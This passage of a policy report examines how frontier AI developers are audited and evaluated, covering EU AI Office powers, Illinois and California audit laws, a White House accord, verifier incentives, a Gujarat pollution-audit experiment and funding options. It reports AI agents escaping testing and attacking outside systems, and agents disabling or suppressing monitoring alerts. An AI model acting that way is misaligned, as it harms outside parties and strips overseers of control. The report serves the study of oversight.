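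The Code is also used to score companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares external testing at eight developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, with the Code's requirements.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission usually begins with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts would act on the regulator's behalf, so they would not need the developer's invitation.

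The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Another asked developers of advanced models about security, monitoring after release and their use of independent evaluators.

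Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. On 6 November, the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about the incidents in which their agents had attacked outside systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and did not have complete information. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

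Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, which would exclude those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests this broad reading could lead to legal disputes. Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after a model escaped, which is too late for an outside evaluator to prevent the escape.

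Public reports up to early December mention no Commission evaluation of a model under Article 92 and no fine under these rules. Virkkunen has said that formal investigations are possible. The AI Office's capacity is another constraint. In 2025, the chairs recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that it would struggle to recruit specialists without higher pay and faster hiring.

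The AI Office is considering whether evaluators should work inside companies. On 27 November, it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what such evaluators should see, when a company may redact their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks about cooling-off periods for evaluators. It cites Apollo Research's principles and AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), as examples of what a proposal could cover.

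The workshop won't itself create a legal duty, but the Code already requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations. If the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risks, it could argue that a signatory offering only a few weeks of outside testing had not met this requirement.

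## Independent audits in American state law and the White House accord

Under the European code, outsiders test a company's models, but the company assesses whether it has followed its own safety framework. From January 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to make that assessment. California has instead written rules for auditors, and the White House has obtained a promise from six companies to use independent auditors.

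### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety of frontier models, after California and New York, and the first to require an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It applies wherever the developer is based, as long as people in Illinois can use its models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of such models today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

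The audit requirement applies only to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up that had trained an extremely capable model but had not yet sold much would be exempt, even if its staff used the model heavily in their own research.

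Each large developer must publish a framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. Covering internal use fills a gap in the European rules, which require a full assessment mainly for released models.

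The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. The law firm Akerman loosely compares this approach to securities law, because Illinois makes companies disclose their practices and leaves the public to judge them, rather than deciding which models are good or bad.

A company might promise in its framework that a senior manager will review every serious alert about its own AI agents within 24 hours. An auditor could draw 200 of the year's alerts at random and compare the time of each alert with the time of its review. If the manager was late on 30 of them, the company broke its promise in about 15% of cases, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the company had instead promised a "timely" review, the auditor would first have to decide what that meant. Neither audit would establish whether 24 hours is soon enough to stop an attack.

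Illinois's SB 315 sets rules for auditor access, record-keeping and publication of the results. Publication lets researchers compare audits of different companies and notice when one auditor is much easier to satisfy than the rest. But developers still hire and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that worries critics of Anthropic's deal with Accenture.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must have an audit, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The larger companies probably have more to fear from a damaging audit report than from the penalty, because customers, investors and other regulators could see the report.

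Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. According to Wilson Sonsini, the framework requirement takes effect with the audit requirement in 2028, so companies have until then to decide what an auditor will hold them to. They must address every subject on the state's list, but they can do so vaguely.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates **independent verification organisations**, which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies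 it assesses. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

A verification organisation can charge the company it assesses normal market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

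Senator Jerry McNerney's bill does not require developers to hire an auditor, and his office describes the scheme as voluntary. The main legal benefit of an audit is small. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court could take it into account and still find against the company.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as far as these are within the audit's scope. It must also give the evidence for the results, suggest remedies where appropriate, and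 describe anything the auditor could not assess. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence:

- An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or other relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
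- It can't audit its own work.
- It can't assign someone who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months.
- The people doing the audit can't seek or accept work at the company while the audit is under way.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature removed this cooling-off period. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's independence rules.

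These rules would still exclude some arrangements that developers made in 2026, at least for covered audits. Accenture might fail the business-relationship test as an auditor of Anthropic, because it sells services built around Claude. Goodfire could not audit any part of OpenAI's training process that it had materially helped develop.

The audits of developers that Illinois requires would be more convincing if they came from organisations that California had vetted. However, California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins, and the registry opens a year later, so the first Illinois auditors may have no official recognition from either state.

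Neither California law requires embedded evaluators. Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

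### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave unverified

The most obvious law for a Californian auditor to check is SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also protects whistleblowers, as Nolan reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resembles it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties these laws share, such as assessing risks and reporting on new models and incidents.

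An outsider can check that these documents exist and cover the required subjects, but usually can't check whether they are true. Akerman concludes that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). A watchdog without access to the company can compare public documents, but it can't inspect the records that would settle such a dispute. The whistleblower rules make it safer for employees to report what they have seen, but an employee still has to notice the violation and be willing to report it.

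### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Large companies check their accounts in a similar way, with managers running the controls, an outside firm examining them and a board committee hearing the results.

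The audit clause can't be enforced because the accord is voluntary and no statute backs it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls it nonbinding, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that never appointed an auditor, or dismissed one after a bad report, would breach the accord but would not violate any law that requires an audit. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but an overseer without legal powers can only ask a company to cooperate.

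The promise could still have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had examined its controls, a state might be able to sue it for deception. In its November lawsuit, California makes a similar argument about OpenAI's safety statements. But a company can avoid this risk by being honest about having no auditor, since the lawsuit would punish the deception, not the missing audit.

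Only Congress could make the promise legally binding nationwide. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require testing under federal law. It has some bipartisan support, including from Republican Jay Obernolte. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, and the bill was still at the committee stage when Jefferson Public Radio reported on it in October.

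| Instrument | What it makes checkable | Outside audit required? | Who receives the findings | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a large developer follows its framework | Yes, every year | The public, under the law's publication rules | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Whether a verification organisation is competent and independent | No | No duty to report findings about a company | Criteria due by January 2028 |
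| California AB 1405 | Who an auditor is and which standards it uses | No, but auditors must register | The audited company | January 2029 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | What a developer has promised and disclosed | No | No audit findings to receive | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Whether a signatory has kept a public promise | Promised, but not enforceable | Not known | Signed September 2026 |

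### The theory of licensed private verifiers

SB 813 grew out of a broader debate about whether private organisations could do much of the work of regulating AI. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version of the idea in 2023. The nonprofit Fathom, led by Andrew Freedman, has since developed a similar one. Scholl, who criticises both in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how Fathom's scheme would work:

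1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, such as how much harm is acceptable, and leaves the methods of measurement to others.
2. It licenses private verification organisations.
3. A developer can choose to join. It must then get a certificate from one of the licensed organisations, and in return receives protection from some kinds of legal liability.
4. If an organisation fails to ensure that the standards are met, the government can take away its licence.

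In this scheme, elected officials would decide how much risk the public should bear, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Competition should encourage verifiers to develop better and cheaper tests. The government would not need to employ hundreds of people who can analyze a frontier model in detail. Freedman argues that separating the two roles could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

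Scholl doubts that facts can be insulated in this way. He points out that vaccines are politically contested despite the evidence that they are safe. His more important objection is that a developer that wants a certificate will prefer a verifier that is quick, cheap and undemanding, so a verifier that requires more than the government's minimum will lose customers.

He compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused to give the top rating would lose business immediately, while the penalty for an inflated rating would come years later and be too small to threaten the agency. The agencies had government approval, as Fathom's verifiers would, but they still gave ratings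 that had little to do with the real risk.

Customers sometimes provide the missing pressure for strict standards. Someone buying a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because they would suffer if it burned down. But the buyer of an AI system may care less about a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, and might even see a lenient certificate as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

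Fathom's design addresses this by making a verifier's licence revocable. If the threat of losing it is serious enough, leniency will be against the verifier's commercial interest. Whether the threat works depends on how soon the government can recognise a bad verifier, which is difficult when the harm is rare.

An example with invented numbers shows how difficult it is to identify a careless verifier from outcomes alone. Suppose the government accepts a 1% chance per year that a developer's models cause a catastrophe, and a careless verifier certifies a developer whose actual chance is 5%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95% (0.99⁵) at the accepted level of risk and about 77% (0.95⁵) at the higher one. The government would most likely see a clean record in either case, so it would have little reason to revoke the verifier's licence until after a disaster.

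The government could act sooner if it judged verifiers on their work as well as on outcomes. A second organisation could repeat a sample of their tests, or the government could check whether verifiers had missed warning signs before smaller incidents. SB 813 allows for some of this, since decisions to remove a verifier must take into account poor documentation, conflicts of interest and failure to follow appropriate standards.

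Scholl also notes that Fathom's plan does not give verifiers the power to impose meaningful penalties on developers, which Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators. A verifier could refuse a certificate, but it would then lose the client's fees. A penalty short of refusal would let it punish a fault without dropping the client, though a developer that could change verifiers could still leave strict ones.

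Assigning verifiers at random could prevent shopping around. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. That is true if every licensed organisation gets the same share of the work. The government could instead give more assignments to organisations whose findings held up when others repeated them, so that they competed on accuracy. This would require measuring accuracy reliably, which evaluation awareness makes difficult.

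Others would change who pays the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who also compares evaluators to rating agencies, wants companies and governments to pay them from a common pool. Evaluators would still depend on developers for access, which can create a similar pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator who worked on both September laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

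California adopted only part of Fathom's scheme. SB 813 contains no protection from liability and no outcome-based limit on risk. A developer therefore has less to gain from a lenient certificate than a bank had from a top credit rating, but it also has little reason to seek an assessment. The law may be most useful for providing a list of competent auditors that other states or future laws can refer to.

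Scholl's objection also applies to Illinois, where developers choose and hire their auditors, but with less force. A credit rating is a judgement about the future, so a lenient one can look reasonable for years, whereas an Illinois audit mostly covers what a company has already done. If an auditor wrongly reports that a manager reviewed every alert on time, a regulator or a later auditor can find the error in the logs. Auditors have more room to be lenient when they interpret vague promises and choose which records to examine.

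Bauer-Kahan believes that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, because a legal minimum will improve the practice of a company that would otherwise have had no audit but could encourage a more careful company to treat the minimum as enough.

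### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, without waiting for an audit system. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims, both under general law. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested its models. The second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning it threatened a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

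According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Losing control of an agent is not always as serious as a cyberattack, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to an intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

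California's complaint against OpenAI seems to use outside evaluators' findings as supporting evidence. Its counts of the agents involved, as given in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), match those that the METR and Redwood investigators published in August, so the state probably took them from that investigation, directly or through later accounts. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's own publications. One of these, from October, disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

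OpenAI uses the outside investigation in its defence. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited the publication of independent reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done. He also said that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. The investigation is decent evidence that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders see embarrassing records, but much weaker evidence that the company had taken proper precautions, because it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which are central to the state's case.

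The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

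In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, a judge can order a company to produce documents. The METR and Redwood team, as invited evaluators, had no way to enforce their requests. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

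Ho's other possible benefit is an order requiring OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. This would matter more than the civil penalties, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more.

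An audit like the one in Illinois might have found some of these problems earlier. If OpenAI's framework had promised continuous monitoring of agents during internal tests, an auditor could have looked for gaps in the records before July. Without a specific promise, the auditor might have had nothing to report. California, however, can argue that OpenAI's testing was unsafe regardless of what its framework said.

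## A field experiment on who pays the auditor

Illinois will let developers choose and pay the auditors who check them, as companies have long done with accountants. The collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s is the usual example of how this arrangement can fail. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron failed.

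In 2002, the US Congress put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that can investigate and fine them, and restricted the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

We can't tell from Enron alone how much the payment mattered, because nobody knows what Andersen would have reported if someone else had paid it. An experiment can make that comparison. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

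### Pollution audits before the experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to conduct these audits. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information, even though its rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile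 plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
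2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

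These parts support one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors were not assigned at random.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old arrangement, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

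### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The repeat measurements found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. The auditors had apparently made up figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them. So the improvement did not come just from more honest firms joining the scheme.

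About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. When auditors reported honestly, the worst polluters therefore had a much stronger reason to clean up than plants slightly over the limit.

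Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but they did not randomise that change. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them. Finally, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so although the experiment shows what happens when the plant stops paying, it did not test permanent funding by an industry or a government.

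### How much of this applies to AI

An AI evaluator, too, probably has less reason to please a developer that can't choose, dismiss or pay it. Gujarat already required auditors to be licensed and to rotate between clients, so the experiment also suggests that these rules are not enough while the client still pays. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotation for AI evaluators too, but alongside a change in who pays.

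Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. A pollution level has a true value, and a second laboratory can take another sample from the same pipe. Some facts about an AI company can be rechecked in a similar way, such as whether managers reviewed safety alerts on time. But there is no comparable way to measure whether a model would sabotage research if it had the chance. Even the length of the tasks a model can complete may be uncertain, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to larger systems and groups of interacting agents.

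Without a true value to check results against, a bonus for accuracy could end up rewarding evaluators for agreeing with each other. Suppose two evaluators use the same popular test, which misses a certain kind of deception. Their results match, so both get the bonus. A third evaluator designs a better test and finds the deception, but gets no bonus because its result differs from the others'.

One alternative is to create a true value against which to check the auditor's report. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could remove a week of monitoring records from the copy an auditor receives, or give an evaluator a model with a hidden fault. This would catch an auditor who had not done the work. It would be a weaker test of skill, because a planted fault may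 be easier to find than a real one. METR made this point about Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

Gujarat also had far more audits to learn from. The researchers had over 13,000 readings from audit reports, enough to make the cluster just below the limit obvious. If outsiders carried out a dozen major evaluations of frontier models in a year, repeating 20% of them would mean two or three repeats, which would reveal only the crudest bias.

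Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, but only one or two AI evaluators might be qualified to assess a given risk. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as it is in financial auditing.

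Finally, plants in Gujarat had a legal duty to submit an audit, whereas a developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see, whoever pays them. Paying assessors from a pool would not address Mother Jones's objection that OpenAI gave its four assessors very different amounts of time and access.

### How evaluators are funded in 2026

AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from the companies they assess. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture a fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model".

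METR relies on donations. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropic donors. In August 2026, its *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The money is for a broad programme, including risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of companies' monitoring systems. If each employee costs $700,000 a year, including overheads, $71 million would pay for about 50 people for two years.

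METR lists foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters, and earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. Its ban on money from AI companies also covers donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

METR does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. This was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. A developer that disliked a report could end the free use. METR could then pay to use a public model, but it would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

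Philanthropy avoids the conflict of interest that Andersen had with Enron, but donors can change their priorities or stop giving. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a large field of evaluators. METR has succeeded in raising money, but a less well-known evaluator might not be able to.

### Four alternatives

Brundage and colleagues think the field urgently needs to explore other ways of paying evaluators, but they don't recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence. The table compares the main options.

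| Source of money | Who would choose the evaluator | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's administrator | Developers' willingness to keep contributing |
| Compulsory levy | A regulator, or a body it appoints | The levy's rate and the industry's spending |
| Insurers | The insurer | What the policy covers |
| Public money | A government agency | Budgets and political priorities |

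Koivula and Tlaie suggest a **pooled industry fund**, to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for evaluators, and choose and pay them. It would also need a protected way for evaluators to report interference.

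With the fund, developers would no longer pay auditors directly, but a voluntary contributor could still threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to provide the initial funding. This is practical, but the Forum prefers developers to decide when and how deeply outsiders get involved. The fund's independence would therefore depend heavily on who wrote its rules.

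A law could turn the contribution into a compulsory levy, so a company could not stop paying because it disliked a report. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. However, if the levy were a share of spending on AI, evaluators would have a financial interest in the industry's growth. If a finding led companies to slow down, evaluators would have less money to look for the next problem. Setting a fixed annual budget and dividing its cost among developers would avoid this.

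An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to hire an accurate evaluator. In an early precedent, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone. The association became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

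Insurance works less well for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, an accident that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion, so the insurer has little reason to pay an evaluator to distinguish between them. It also has no reason to care about harm the developer is not liable for. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want stronger liability laws to accompany insurance. Insurers may also refuse to insure developers, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

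A government can fund evaluators and give them a legal right of access, which none of the private options can do alone. The European Commission's power to appoint experts to examine a model is a step in this direction. But a new government could cut the budget, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to win may not welcome bad news about them. Paying several independent evaluators from a fund with a budget fixed for several years would offer some protection.

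The best of these options seems to be a compulsory levy that a regulator collects and an independent body spends, because it comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement and does not rely on developers' goodwill. It would still need a law that guarantees access.

### Too few people, and too many ties between them

Better funding can't quickly produce more evaluators. If three developers each paid $50 million a year into a pool, it could employ about 210 people at the assumed cost of $700,000 per person. That is a large share of the few hundred specialists in the field, many of whom already have jobs. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff when Brundage and colleagues made their estimate. Unless it has grown, the team of six it is sending to OpenAI is at least 30% of the organisation.

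Evaluators and developers want to hire the same people. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes of METR explains that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model. METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work at those companies, so it has to compete with them on pay.

This leads to conflicts of interest that a payment pool can't fix. Someone who leaves a developer may still own shares that they can't sell yet. If they hold $2 million worth and their report lowers the company's value by 5%, they lose $100,000. The hope of a future job can also bias an evaluator, so Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. METR says it tries to reduce such conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain.

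Strict rules would make the shortage worse, since people who recently left a company often know the most about how it works. A reasonable compromise would let them assess other developers but bar them from assessing their former employer for a year or two, and for as long as they hold its shares.

The shortage is less severe for conventional computer security, which many firms can already test, and for checking whether staff followed a written procedure, which accounting firms know how to do. These checks are also the easiest for a second auditor to repeat. A regulator could start with them, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a pool and having others recheck their work, while specialists develop better ways to assess the models themselves.

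## Plans for building verification up in steps

Three plans for extending outside verification would have companies begin with checks that outsiders can already do and use them to make harder ones possible. The research centre GovAI has a plan for reviewing whether a company follows its own safety framework. AVERI has a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Dario Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators and ends with governments agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

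### GovAI's six questions

Homewood and colleagues say a company that wants a compliance review has six things to decide: who conducts it, what information the reviewer can use, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what outsiders learn, how the findings affect decisions about models, and when reviews take place. For each, they suggest a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. The table's entries are examples of how a company's answers could progress, not GovAI's own recommendations.

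| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One accounting or law firm | A firm paired with an AI evaluator | The same pair, with a second team rechecking a sample |
| What information? | Documents the company selects | More documents, plus interviews | Any relevant records and staff |
| How? | Compare conduct with the framework's text | Turn the text into specific controls and look for each one | Also test whether the controls work |
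| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the findings | The full report, with redactions marked |
| What follows from a breach? | Managers receive the findings | The board must respond | The company holds back new models until it fixes a serious breach |
| When? | Once, as a trial | Every year | Every year, and after major changes or incidents |

A company can be further along on some aspects of verification than on others. Anthropic's reviews take place about once a year, which is fairly ambitious, but they cover only whether the company followed its procedures.

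Homewood and colleagues list cost and reputational damage among the main drawbacks of third-party review, which are both reasons to start small. The first review at any company will probably find gaps, and publishing them could make the company look worse than a rival that has never been reviewed. A private trial gives the company time to fix the gaps first. The trial could become permanent, however, so the company should announce in advance when it will publish its first full review.

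### AVERI's four levels

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Main methods | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities, read documents, interview key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
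| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety cases, staff in several departments | Repeat some company tests, compare decisions with policy, check that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision | Monitor continuously, account for computing power, review major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
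| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including physical sites | Verify hardware, inspect without warning, attack the verification system itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. The cost estimate for AAL-4 looks low. At the $700,000 per employee assumed earlier for METR, $5 million a year would pay for about seven people, but AAL-4 requires several independent teams to cover everything a company does.

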